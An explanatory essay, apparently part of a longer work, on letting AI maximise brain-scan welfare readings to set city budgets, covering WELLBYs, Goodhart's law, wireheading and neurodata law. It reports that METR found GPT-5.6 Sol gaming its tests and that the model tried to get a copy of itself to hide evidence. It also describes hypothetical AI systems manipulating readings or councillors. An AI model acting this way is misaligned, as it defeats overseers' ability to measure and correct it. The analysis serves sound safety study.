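British officials can already count gains in well-being without brain scans. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) supplements the Green Book, the government's manual for assessing public spending. It describes four survey questions that ask people to rate, from 0 to 10, how satisfied they are with their lives, how worthwhile they find the things they do, and how happy and how anxious they felt yesterday.

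Officials convert life satisfaction into money to compare it with costs. The UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* recommends a central value of £13,000 for one WELLBY. HACT's *Measuring life satisfaction* gives the range as £10,000 to £16,000. The low figure comes from the value the government already puts on a year of healthy life, and the high one from research on income and life satisfaction.

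Suppose a night bus in a British city costs £7 million and raises the life satisfaction of 2,000 people by 0.3 points for a year. That gain is 600 WELLBYs, worth £7.8 million at the central value, so the bus seems worth the money. At the low value, the gain is worth only £6 million, which is less than the bus costs. The Scottish Government has used the same method to value moving people from unemployment into work, which is associated with higher life satisfaction even after researchers allow for income.

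A WELLBY has the same price whoever gains it, so a night cleaner's extra point counts as much as a banker's. This removes the advantage that willingness to pay gives the rich. The price is also the same at every level, so a step from 2 to 3 counts as much as a step from 9 to 10. The method adds up survey points without weighting them and treats each point as an equal amount of welfare.

Officials do not have to allocate money by the total, though. In *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government says it does not choose projects solely by their ratio of benefits to costs. Officials also consider risks, effects they cannot express in money, and who gains and who loses. The fifth premise is stronger because it requires the money to go to the project with the highest score.

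Many people in Britain would not want to allocate by the plain sum. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, surveyed 300 people chosen to reflect the UK population. They described five lives, from someone who loves her job, family and sport to someone too ill to work and always lonely. Participants chose between a middling life for certain and a gamble on a better or worse one. Then, as policymakers, they chose whether to give everyone the same life or to give some people a better life and others a worse one, without knowing which they would get.

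When the choices did not involve death, 79 percent of participants were averse to risk for themselves and 87 percent were averse to inequality. The typical participant gave a loss 2.2 times the weight of an equal gain in her own life, and 4 times the weight of an equal gain in society. Aversion to inequality had no clear relation to political views. Cooper and colleagues calculated what level of life satisfaction, shared by everyone, would be as good as the actual British distribution, whose average is 7.45. The results ranged from 5.69 to 6.99, depending on which choices they used and how they combined participants' responses.

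The lowest figure would mean giving up almost 1.8 points of average life satisfaction for equality, but this estimate is probably too high. Some questions involved chances as small as one in a million, and people tend to overweight small chances. When the researchers corrected for this using typical results from earlier work, the sacrifice fell to between 0.3 and 0.74 points. Some of the sacrifice may also reflect a belief that a step low on the scale adds more welfare than a step higher up, rather than priority for the worse off.

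The results also fit badly with Harsanyi's conditions. An impartial person who accepted them would treat inequality between people as she treats risk in one life, yet 73 percent of participants were more averse to inequality than to risk. These participants may reject one of the conditions, or they may be more careful with other people's lives than with their own. Cooper and colleagues want to adjust the WELLBY for aversion to inequality. They also recommend that no AI system relying on such figures operate without human supervision.

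### What scans would add and what they would cost

Brain data could capture momentary feelings, which the life satisfaction ratings behind WELLBYs partly miss, and could cover people who cannot answer a survey. Cooper and colleagues also warn that people may misreport their well-being to influence policy. Residents who expect a scan might answer more honestly, as Krajbich's participants did.

Scanning everybody would be too expensive. Research centres typically charge several hundred euros for an hour in an fMRI scanner. If a session costs €500, scanning the 12,000 people who would benefit from the bus or the barriers, once before and once after, would cost €12 million, which is more than the €10 million the city has to spend on the project itself.

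A random sample is enough to estimate the total gain, which is the average gain multiplied by the number of people. Similarly, Antonio Rangel, one of Krajbich's co-authors, suggested to Caltech that instead of holding a vote on a new highway, a government could scan a random sample of the people who would benefit to see whether it was worth building.

The sample would have to be fairly large. Suppose a neighbouring city has built the same two projects, and individual gains vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. For the bus's lead of 1,000 points to be twice its standard error, researchers would have to scan about 1,900 of the 12,000 people twice, which would cost about €1.9 million. The city could reuse the results in later decisions, but asking the same people a survey question twice would cost far less.

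That calculation assumes perfect readings. With a program that is right 60 percent of the time, like the one in Krajbich's first test, the share of people it labels as placing a high value on the highway is

$$p = 0.6h + 0.4(1 - h) = 0.4 + 0.2h$$

where $h$ is the true share. An error of one percentage point in $p$ becomes an error of five points in $h$, so the sample has to be about 25 times as large as with a perfect program when opinion is evenly split. A larger sample would not remove systematic bias, such as politeness that a decoder has learned from people's ratings.

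Sampling works less well if the city gives priority to the worse off. Suppose a man's welfare is always 4, but an unreliable scanner gives 1 half the time and 7 the other half. The average reading is correct, but the average square root of the readings is 1.82 instead of 2, so measurement error would count as hardship. A sample might also show that one resident in twenty is close to the bottom of the scale without showing which ones. The city would have to scan or ask Petra herself to find out that she is at 2.

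## What happens when an AI maximises the reading

The sixth premise is that an AI system maximising the reading would raise welfare. This could be false even if the first five are true, because the reading may stop tracking welfare once a system has ten million euros a year to spend on raising the reading.

### Decoding, predicting and choosing

AI could do three jobs for the city. It could decode residents' scans, predict how the bus and the barriers would change their readings, or choose which project gets the money.

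A decoder sometimes scores an alert resident as happy, but it does nothing to make such errors more likely. A predictive system can do more harm, because the council may pick the wrong project if the forecast for the bus is too high. With only two projects, though, councillors can read both forecasts and ask why a bus would make 2,000 people so much happier.

An AI system that chooses policies may compare thousands that no councillor has read, and it keeps the one with the highest predicted reading. A policy can rank first because it would make people better off, or because an error in the decoder or the forecast inflates its predicted reading. The more policies the system compares, the more likely it is to find such an error. If the system also retrains the decoder, it could raise the reading without doing anything for residents.

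### The best of a thousand policies

This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes his 1975 observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it "for control purposes". Part of the problem arises even when the errors are random and unbiased.

Suppose the system compares 1,000 policies. Write $w$ for the welfare a policy would produce, relative to the average policy, and $e$ for the error in its reading:

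$$r = w + e$$

Let $w$ and $e$ be unrelated, and let each follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The readings then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best reading averages about 4.6. But a policy gets a reading of 4.6 partly by being good and partly by being lucky. Its expected welfare is

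$$E[w \mid r] = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_w^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,r = \frac{1}{2} \times 4.6 = 2.3$$

The city expects 4.6 and gets 2.3. That is still better than choosing at random, which would give 0 on average. With a perfect measure, the city would have chosen a policy worth about 3.2. Scott Garrabrant, in *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), calls this the most benign form of Goodhart's law, because the option with the highest reading is still the best to pick.

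The formula also shows how to correct for the error, and the correction can change the decision. Suppose one policy has a reading of 4 and an error with a standard deviation of 1, while a better-studied policy has a reading of 3 and an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Expected welfare is 2.0 under the first policy and 2.4 under the second, so the city should choose the second despite its lower reading.

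The correction depends on very large errors being very rare, as they are on a bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of optimising a measure depends critically on how common large errors are. They call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the real goal, and strong when it is harmful.

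Suppose that in the city, one policy in 1,000 makes the decoder fail and show a reading of 20, whatever the policy does for welfare. On average, these policies are no better or worse for welfare than the others.

| Policies compared | Chance that at least one is faulty | Average welfare from the policy with the highest reading |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.8 |
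| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 0.0 |

Comparing more policies helps at first, but comparing too many undoes the benefit. If the faulty policies also did real damage, say 5 points each, comparing 1,000 policies would on average leave residents 2.3 points worse off than the average policy. A more powerful system would therefore be worse for the city than a weak one with the same objective function and decoder.

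### How the reading comes apart from welfare

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts these failures into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial kinds. Selecting lucky errors along with good policies is a regressional failure.

In extremal cases, optimisation pushes the measure beyond the range in which anyone has checked it. Suppose researchers trained the decoder on people whose activity $a$ in some brain region ran from 0 to 5, and it learned that hedonic tone equals $a$. The true relationship is

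$$h = a - 0.02a^2$$

When activity is at 5, the decoder is off by only half a point, too little to notice among the noise. If a drug drives activity to 50, the reading is 50 but the person feels no pleasure. Above 50, she feels worse as the reading rises. More scans of ordinary life would hardly help correct the decoder, because they wouldn't include activity that high.

Causal failures occur when the system raises the reading without improving welfare. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict how people would rate an answer, much as a decoder learns from ratings of pain. If informative answers tend to be long, the reward model may learn to score long answers highly, and a system trained to raise that score will produce longer answers that are no better. A happiness decoder could similarly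 learn to rely on signs of a good night's sleep, because people who sleep well usually feel better. The system might then recommend sedatives that produce the same signs in people who wake up miserable.

An AI could raise the readings more easily by manipulating expectations. Rutledge and colleagues found that pleasant surprises briefly raise people's happiness. A system that had learned this could advise the council to announce that the night bus was cancelled, then launch it a few days before the annual scans. The surprise would sharply raise the cleaner's reading, and the city would record an improvement that would mostly be gone by the following month.

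The adversarial kind involves other people with their own goals. If the bus company's contract depends on passengers' readings, it may hand out chocolate outside the scanning centre. Residents who know that money goes where readings are likely to rise most could hold a hand in iced water before the first scan but not the second. Manheim and Garrabrant recall the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in India offered a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

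### Machines trained on smiles

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed giving machines a learned measure of happiness as their goal before the technology to do so existed. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), he suggested that developers first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values, rewarding them when people were happy. Hibbard thought this would be safer than giving machines laws, in which a very intelligent machine might find loopholes. He also warned against reducing a machine's values to one number, such as average human happiness, because that could reward behaviour that caused unhappy people to die. He compared the values he had in mind to those of a mother who values each child and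 puts her energy where it is needed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, objected on a mailing list in 2003 that a drug he called "euphoride" or vast numbers of tiny mannequins would satisfy such a goal. Hibbard (2003) answered that an intelligent machine would build a model of the world that links happiness to a loving family, freedom, friends and useful work. He wrote that a baby's love for its mother also starts from warmth and milk and grows into something much richer. He added that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

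Yudkowsky later asked whether Hibbard's machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this scenario contradictory because it assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face.

Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories* gives two replies. One is that examples never fully determine a concept. He tells a story, which he admits may be untrue, about a neural network that seemed to recognise camouflaged tanks but had learned to recognise clouds, because all the photos with tanks were taken on cloudy days. A machine that has seen only human smiles and frowns has learned nothing definite about objects unlike either, so it could classify them in a way its designers would hate.

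In his other reply, he supposes that Hibbard has a perfect detector of human smiles. While the machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people, so the design seems to work. Once it is powerful enough, it can fix people's faces in a permanent smile.

Hibbard was right that a very capable machine could tell a smiley from a face. That answers the galaxy example but not the permanent smile, because a machine could model human happiness in detail and still produce fixed smiles if its designers told it to maximise smiles. Hibbard cares about his wife, and the sound of her voice is only a sign of how she is, so he wouldn't replace her with a recording. But his proposal made such signs the machine's goal. He later accepted this point, writing in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that his proposal might cause AI systems to alter people so that they expressed more happiness.

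### Pleasure by electrode

An AI might be able to manipulate a brain reading, although it seems harder to fake than a smile because a decoder measures the brain rather than the face. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that a machine told to make us smile could paralyse our facial muscles. As the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies recounts, forbidding it to interfere with those muscles would not help, because it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. A machine told to make us happy could put electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains and leave them on.

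In Bostrom's example, a machine with the goal of making its sponsor happy would begin by giving useful answers and earning money, because it could not yet do anything more effective. Its performance would improve as it became more capable, until it could implant electrodes in the sponsor's brain. The city would therefore learn little from a successful trial with buses and barriers about how a system with far more options would behave.

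Electrical stimulation of the brain can take over behaviour. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a current into certain parts of their brains. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman with an electrode in her thalamus, implanted to treat chronic pain, who found that it also produced erotic sensations. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the stimulator's dial.

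These cases do not show that the electrodes produced great happiness. If the brain handles wanting and liking separately, as Berridge argues, a current could create an intense urge for more current with little pleasure. A decoder that relied on reward signals would give the rat an excellent score either way. Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?* describes another of Bostrom's examples, in which a machine tries to maximise human pleasure by filling vats with trillions of dopamine circuits. The same doubt applies here, because the vats might contain no pleasure at all.

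But if the pleasure is real, a committed hedonist has no objection to the electrode itself, provided that the pleasure lasts and doesn't deprive other people of more pleasure than it gives. The hedonist can object that the woman with the thalamic electrode was ruining her health, and that a population in that state could not grow food or repair the electrodes. If a machine solved these problems, the hedonist would have to approve. People who would refuse Nozick's experience machine will think that welfare has been lost, but they are rejecting the first premise. Even if hedonism is true, the sixth premise fails when the reading rises and pleasure doesn't.

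### Score-seeking in current models

A city's AI system cannot implant electrodes today, so a more immediate concern is whether capable systems look for ways to raise a score without doing the task. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not cover deliberate manipulation of the measure because its 2022 models were not powerful enough to attempt it. The paper warned that later systems might be, and that its results might then no longer apply.

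Tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that this has begun to happen. The research organisation METR (2026) gave the model software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR used more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

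METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits bugs in the test or uses methods the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| How METR treats the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
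|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. A city that used such a score as its objective would in effect count the cheating as success, and would rate the least deserved figure in the table as the best.

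Scoring software tasks is different from setting budgets for night buses, and METR notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. Still, the model broke rules that came with these tasks, whereas a system told only to raise a brain reading could hand out sedatives without breaking any rule.

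### Better measures and outside audits

An obvious remedy is to use several measures at once. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, point out that electrodes would hardly satisfy PERMA, a psychological model of well-being that covers positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. Averaging measures also reduces error. If the city averages four readings with independent errors of the same size, the expected welfare from the highest-scoring of 1,000 policies rises from 2.3 to 2.9.

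The errors have to be independent, however, and decoders trained on the same kind of ratings will share those ratings' biases. Anything missing from all the measures, such as friendship or clean rivers, also remains at risk. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) reports that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell formalised the worry that omitting some of our preferences from an AI system's goal can be catastrophic once the system uses resources optimally.

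Aliman and Kester also show that a good measure of flourishing is not enough if the rule for combining people's scores is bad. A machine told to make everyone flourish could secretly kill people until only a few flourishing ones were left. If nine residents are at 6 and one is at 1, their average is 5.5, and it rises to 6 if the unhappy one dies. Hibbard's later design keeps the dead in the average with a value of 0, so the death would lower the average to 5.4. That works on his scale from 0 to 1, where nobody can be below 0. On a scale with negative readings, the design would still reward the death of someone at −2.

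The city could also ask residents to rate their own well-being and compare their answers with the readings. Garrabrant similarly recommends choosing with one measure and estimating the true result with another whose errors are independent. If residents' readings rise by 3 points after a policy but their own ratings do not change, the city should suspend the policy and find out why.

Such an audit would catch a blood-vessel effect or a broken decoder. It is less likely to catch anything that also changes people's answers, such as a euphoric drug, or a bias that the decoder learned from self-reports. It also loses its value if engineers keep adjusting the system until it passes, because the audit then becomes another target. Yudkowsky raised this objection when Hibbard proposed in 2004 that people's agreement should refine the machine's definition of happiness. He argued that a powerful machine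 could manufacture things that resembled people agreeing.

METR has a related worry about its own tests. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was easy to see. If future models show much less bad behaviour, METR might become more concerned, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

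### Restricting the search

A different approach limits what the system may do. A list of permitted means is much safer than a list of forbidden ones, because each ban leaves the next-best trick available, as Bostrom's smile example shows. If the system may choose only among bus routes, noise barriers and park repairs that engineers have already approved, it can't prescribe sedatives. The drawback is that it will miss good policies nobody thought of, and finding those was part of the reason for using AI. The system can also still exploit a measurement error through its choice of bus route, for instance by serving the districts where residents are most polite to researchers.

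The system could also optimise less hard. For extremal cases, Garrabrant suggests quantilisation, which means picking at random from the options that score well instead of taking the top one. In the example with faulty policies, picking at random from the best-scoring 100 of the 1,000 gives an average welfare of about 1.2, against 0.8 for the policy with the highest reading. Only about one of those 100 would be faulty, so the system would rarely choose it. If faulty policies did 5 points of damage, the random pick would still average almost 1.2, while the policy with the highest reading would average −2.3. But with no faulty policies, always taking the highest reading gives 2.3, so quantilisation loses a lot of welfare when the measure is sound. Officials would also have to explain to the other 99 neighbourhoods why a random draw had decided their budget.

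### Uncertainty about the goal

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues for changing the objective. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposed that machines should aim to satisfy human preferences, using people's behaviour as evidence of what those preferences are. A machine would remain uncertain about the preferences, so it would have a reason to let people stop it.

Suppose a policy has a 60 percent chance of raising welfare by 5 points and a 40 percent chance of lowering it by 5. Acting at once is worth 1 point on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the council can tell which case it is, asking first is worth

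$$0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 0 = 3$$

The council can make some mistakes and still be worth asking. If it is wrong with probability $q$ in either case, asking is worth $3 - 5q$, which is better than acting at once as long as $q$ is below 0.4.

This would stop many of the failures above, because a machine that was unsure whether people wanted sedatives would have a reason to ask. But it works only if the designers treat the reading as evidence of welfare. If they define welfare as the reading, the machine has no uncertainty to resolve, and the council's objection carries no information. The machine's uncertainty must also cover the right possibilities. If it assigns zero probability to people being miserable despite a high reading, no number of complaints will change that. A machine that can influence the council may also find it easier to change the councillors' minds than to learn from them.

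Hibbard's 2014 design tries to remove that last incentive by using two systems. The first only observes people and reports a model of them. A false report would not raise its score, which depends on events that have already happened. The second system acts, and it rates each possible future by using the model to predict how people as they are now would value it. Future people with implanted electrodes would approve of them, but the system would not count that approval.

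People's present values can be prejudiced or badly informed, so Hibbard wants the system to update them regularly. This brings back part of the problem, because the system's policies will have shaped the people whose values it learns next. His design also drops hedonic tone as the quantity to maximise, so people's present dislike of a policy counts even if the policy would make them feel wonderful. Aliman and Kester likewise want goals to reflect how people now respond to a simulated future, perhaps in virtual reality, because people are bad at predicting how they will feel.

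### Well-being as an objective for AI

Well-being also has support as a goal for AI outside thought experiments. In *Positive AI*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024) note that Mark Zuckerberg said in 2018 that well-being should be the goal of AI, and they argue for it themselves. They want designers to combine many objectives under that one aim. The difficulties they list would also apply to the city. Designers have to decide which kinds of well-being matter in a given setting, work out whether the system caused a change in well-being, turn people's experiences into numbers, and find interventions that work.

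The "pace layers" problem is particularly awkward for an AI system, because well-being changes slowly and software updates fast. If the city's system learns from new readings every week, it will quickly learn that free cake raises them. It may take years to learn what a better school does, and by then thousands of weekly updates across the city's services may have favoured things like free cake. Averaging over longer periods would help, but the system would take longer to detect its mistakes.

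The international engineers' association IEEE published the best-known standard in this area, IEEE 7010, in 2020. It recommends assessing how an AI system affects human well-being. Developers consult users and other people the system affects, choose indicators from several areas of life, collect data, and revise the system in response, repeating this for as long as it is in use. The standard does not call for a system that maximises the total of these indicators. Van der Maden and colleagues cite a review by Schiff and colleagues in support of such broad frameworks, but acknowledge that it is still unclear whether the existing measures are good enough and what optimising them would do.

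A city could use brain readings in the same way, as a check on decisions it makes by other means. The council might choose the barriers based on cost, health and people's own ratings, then scan a random sample of residents a year later. If people say they are satisfied but their readings suggest more distress than before, officials could investigate why. The system that chooses the barriers would never receive the scans, so the decoder's errors could not influence its choices.

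The protection lasts only while no funding depends on the check. Once a department loses money for poor readings, its managers have a reason to improve them by any means, with or without an AI system. Manheim and Garrabrant quote the social scientist Donald Campbell, who wrote that the more people use a social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". The city would therefore have to keep the scans rare, let independent researchers run them, and investigate a bad result before cutting a department's funding.

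## Consent, privacy and the authority to decide

The seventh premise is that a state may record its residents' brain activity and spend money according to the results. The demands on residents depend on what information the system needs about them.

### What the city would have to collect

One scan per person is not enough. To measure what the bus did for the cleaner, the city needs a recording from before the service started, one from after, and probably a third once she has got used to it. It also has to know that the recordings come from the same woman. People's readings differ for many reasons unrelated to buses, and comparing each person with herself removes the differences that stay constant. If readings have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across people, and one person's two readings have a correlation of $\rho$, the change in her reading has a variance of

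$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

If the city scanned different people each time, the factor $(1-\rho)$ would drop out and, with $\rho$ at 0.8, the variance would be five times as large. The earlier estimate of 1,900 people, at a cost of €1.9 million, assumed linked recordings. Without linking them, the city would have to scan about 5,900 people each time, for €5.9 million.

The link could use a code number instead of a name. The city would still have to record each person's district, her working hours and the projects that had reached her, because the AI system has to learn who benefits from which projects. A handful of these facts may identify someone, and so may the scan itself. In 2015 Emily Finn and colleagues matched 126 people's fMRI scans from one day to their scans from another, and were right more than 90 percent of the time. Anyone with a second scan of the cleaner could therefore find her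 in a file without names.

The city would also have to keep the recordings for years, because whenever engineers improve the decoder, they have to run the new version on old recordings to keep past and present readings comparable. A better decoder might also extract information that residents never agreed to share. Cathy Kipp, who sponsored Colorado's law on brain data, asked in The Colorado Sun (2025) what data collected today might reveal in five years.

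### Who would end up in the sample

Even a compulsory random sample would not represent everybody, because people with some kinds of metal implant and people who panic in confined spaces cannot have fMRI scans, and anyone who objects can ruin a scan by moving her head. Compulsion would also change the feelings that the city wants to measure. Someone ordered into a scanner is likely to be tense the first time and calmer the second, so her reading may improve even if nothing else in her life has. To subtract this effect, researchers would have to use the same scanning schedule for residents whom the project did not reach.

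A paid panel of volunteers avoids compulsion, but volunteers differ from people who refuse. UK Biobank, a large British health study, invited about nine million people, and 5.5 percent took part. Anna Fry and colleagues found in 2017 that the participants were healthier than the general population and less likely to live in poor areas. Payment would attract more people who need money, though perhaps not those who work at night and sleep while the research centre is open.

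Such gaps could reverse the city's decision. Suppose the 2,000 bus passengers fall into two groups:

| Passengers | Number | Gain for each | Share who join the panel | People in the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long night shifts | 1,000 | 5 points | 5% | 50 |
| Short night shifts | 1,000 | 1 point | 15% | 150 |

The true average gain is 3 points, which makes the 6,000 points of the original example. The average in the panel is only 2, so the city would estimate 4,000 points for the bus and build the barriers, which bring 5,000. In general, the error in the average is

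$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p, g)}{\bar p}$$

where $p$ is a person's chance of joining, $g$ is her gain and $\bar p$ is the average chance. A larger panel does not reduce the error. The city could correct it by counting each long-shift worker three times, but only if it knew how long people's shifts were. It could not correct for a difference that it had not recorded.

Consumer headsets would be cheaper still, because the owners have already paid for them. They use EEG, which works less well through thick, tightly curled hair, so the data would underrepresent many Black residents. Buyers also tend to have money to spare and choose when to wear the headset, so the data might overrepresent prosperous people and activities such as meditation. A company would hold the recordings, an arrangement that has already led to a case in Chile's Supreme Court.

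### The Chilean ruling

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require that the law protect brain activity and the information from it. Guido Girardi, one of the senators behind the change, later bought an Insight, an EEG headset made by the American company Emotiv. He complained that Emotiv stored his brain data in its cloud and that his free licence did not let him export them (Supreme Court of Chile, 2023).

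Emotiv replied that Girardi had expressly accepted its terms. It also argued that the data it kept for research were anonymous statistics and so fell outside the data protection law. The court rejected the argument about anonymity. Chilean law requires prior, express and informed consent to scientific research on a person. The court held that this consent must be specific, must state the purpose of the research, and cannot be inferred from what someone agreed to as a customer. It found that selling the headset without a proper official review had violated his rights to mental integrity and privacy. It ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device.

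A city under this ruling could not simply buy recordings that headset owners had made for other reasons, even with names removed. Its legal position would be stronger with a panel whose members had agreed to this exact use. If members could also have their recordings deleted, unhappy people might withdraw more often than happy ones, which could skew the sample over time.

The ruling is clearer about recorded brain data than about the scores that software derives from it. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile's Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* points out that the court did not specify how the law should treat such scores, though the constitution's wording may be broad enough to cover them. In 2024 the health authority concluded that the headset was not a medical device and fell outside its ordinary jurisdiction. A bill with detailed rules has passed the Senate, and a committee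 of the Chamber of Deputies was still holding hearings on it in April 2026.

### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It is not legally binding, but it could become a starting point for binding laws, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. According to a brochure by three of UNESCO's national commissions, the Recommendation prohibits explicit and implicit coercion to use neurotechnology. It also directs governments to prevent any use of neurotechnology for social control or for arbitrary or unlawful surveillance of mental states, and to require an explicit opt-in or a legal basis before anyone collects neural data.

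Compulsory scanning would conflict with the ban on coercion. A city might argue that a new statute gave it a legal basis, but that term concerns the handling of data, which is a separate matter. Implicit coercion is harder to judge. If the city prioritised districts where enough people had agreed to a scan, a cleaner's neighbours might pressure her to take part. A €200 fee for taking part would also be harder for her to refuse than for a banker.

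Inside Privacy lists proportionality among the Recommendation's principles, meaning that the use of neurotechnology should suit its aim and go no further. A city would struggle to justify brain scans under this standard if it could learn nearly as much from a survey. It also could not avoid the rules by switching from scanners to smartwatches, since the Recommendation covers heart rate, eye movements and other data from which someone could infer mental states.

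### The EU's limits on emotion recognition

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* traces the ban to the unequal power between employers and workers and between schools and students. It adds that, under the European Commission's guidelines, the medical exception does not cover general monitoring of well-being, such as checks for stress or burnout. The Act allows emotion recognition elsewhere but classes it as high-risk.

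These rules apply to systems that draw inferences from biometric data, which the Act defines to include personal data about physiological characteristics. That seems to cover brain activity. Bird & Bird's *Neurotechnologies Under The AI Act* reports that the guidelines explicitly mention EEG, and argues that the rules could extend to fMRI and every other neurotechnology used to infer emotions. Some doubt remains because the guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*. One of the Act's recitals also ties the term "biometric data" to the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which counts data as biometric only if they can identify a particular person. Brain scans might pass even that test, since Finn and colleagues used them to identify individuals.

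The city therefore could not scan the cleaner at work, or pupils at the school beside the motorway, to find out how happy they were, but it could scan volunteers at a research centre. Happiness and satisfaction are both on the Act's list of emotions, so the city's decoder would be high-risk. The rules might not cover a pain decoder at all, because the Act treats pain as a physical state. This division is awkward for a hedonist, who puts pain and happiness on one scale.

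An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the amendment did not roll back any rules already in force, so the ban still stands. The amendment also did not postpone the duty to notify people about emotion recognition, which has applied since 2 August 2026, according to The National Law Review.

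ThePrint reports that the Act also bans social scoring based on unrelated personal data, including scoring by welfare agencies. Choosing a bus route from a sample of readings is very different from such scoring, but using the cleaner's own reading to decide her housing benefit would be much closer to it.

### American state laws

Five American states have passed laws on neural data: Colorado and California in 2024, Connecticut and Montana in 2025, and Vermont in 2026 (Pluribus News, *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream*). *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (Collins, 2026) reports that the states have mostly amended consumer privacy laws. In Connecticut, for instance, a company generally may not process neural data unless doing so is reasonably necessary or the consumer expressly consents. Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) describes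 Montana's law as the most extensive, with detailed consent requirements for collection and research. But Montana's definition of neural data excludes non-neural information that comes from physical signs of brain activity, so the law might not cover a happiness score based on heart rate.

Consumer privacy laws generally bind companies and exempt public bodies. They could stop a headset maker from passing its customers' data to a city without consent, but would hardly restrict a city that ran its own scanners. The Colorado Sun reports that the laws in Colorado, California and Montana aim to protect the data, not to regulate the AI systems that might use it. Compulsory scanning would raise a constitutional question. The US Supreme Court has treated a forced blood test as a search since 1966, and a forced brain scan would probably count as one too.

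A city in Chile, the EU or the United States could probably run such a system lawfully with adult volunteers who had given specific consent. The city would still need to justify letting the system set its budget.

### Who decides what makes a life good

Suppose some residents fast for a month each year for religious reasons. They are hungry and tired, and their readings fall, yet they regard the month as one of the best of the year. A system that maximises hedonic tone will count the fast as a loss and favour policies that discourage it.

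The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that governments should secure people's opportunities and let each person decide how to use them. Her example is fasting, which someone with enough food can choose but someone who is starving cannot. In *Who Is the Happy Warrior?* (2008), she criticised basing policy on measured feelings, partly because people reasonably value some painful things, such as grief for a friend or dangerous work for a good cause. Citizens disagree about how much pleasure matters compared with such things, and a government that maximises one mental state takes a side in that disagreement.

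This objection would apply even if hedonism were true. The philosopher David Estlund argues that being right does not give anyone authority over others. A dietitian may know exactly what the cleaner should eat but have no right to choose her dinner. If most residents rejected hedonism, the city would owe them a justification for its budget that did not assume that hedonism is true.

The economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer did much to establish the economics of happiness, but they oppose governments trying to maximise happiness. In *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (2007), they argued that doing so treats citizens as sources of data and ignores their role in making decisions. Some of their research suggests that this role matters to people. They studied more than 6,000 residents of Switzerland and found higher life satisfaction in cantons where citizens could vote directly on more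 questions. The difference was smaller for foreigners, who live under the same policies but cannot vote. However, David Dorn and colleagues reported in 2008 that the link was not robust once they allowed for cultural differences between regions.

A hedonist could accept either result. If having a say makes people happy, the system will detect this in their brain readings and recommend more voting. But the cleaner's right to vote would then depend on how much she enjoyed voting.

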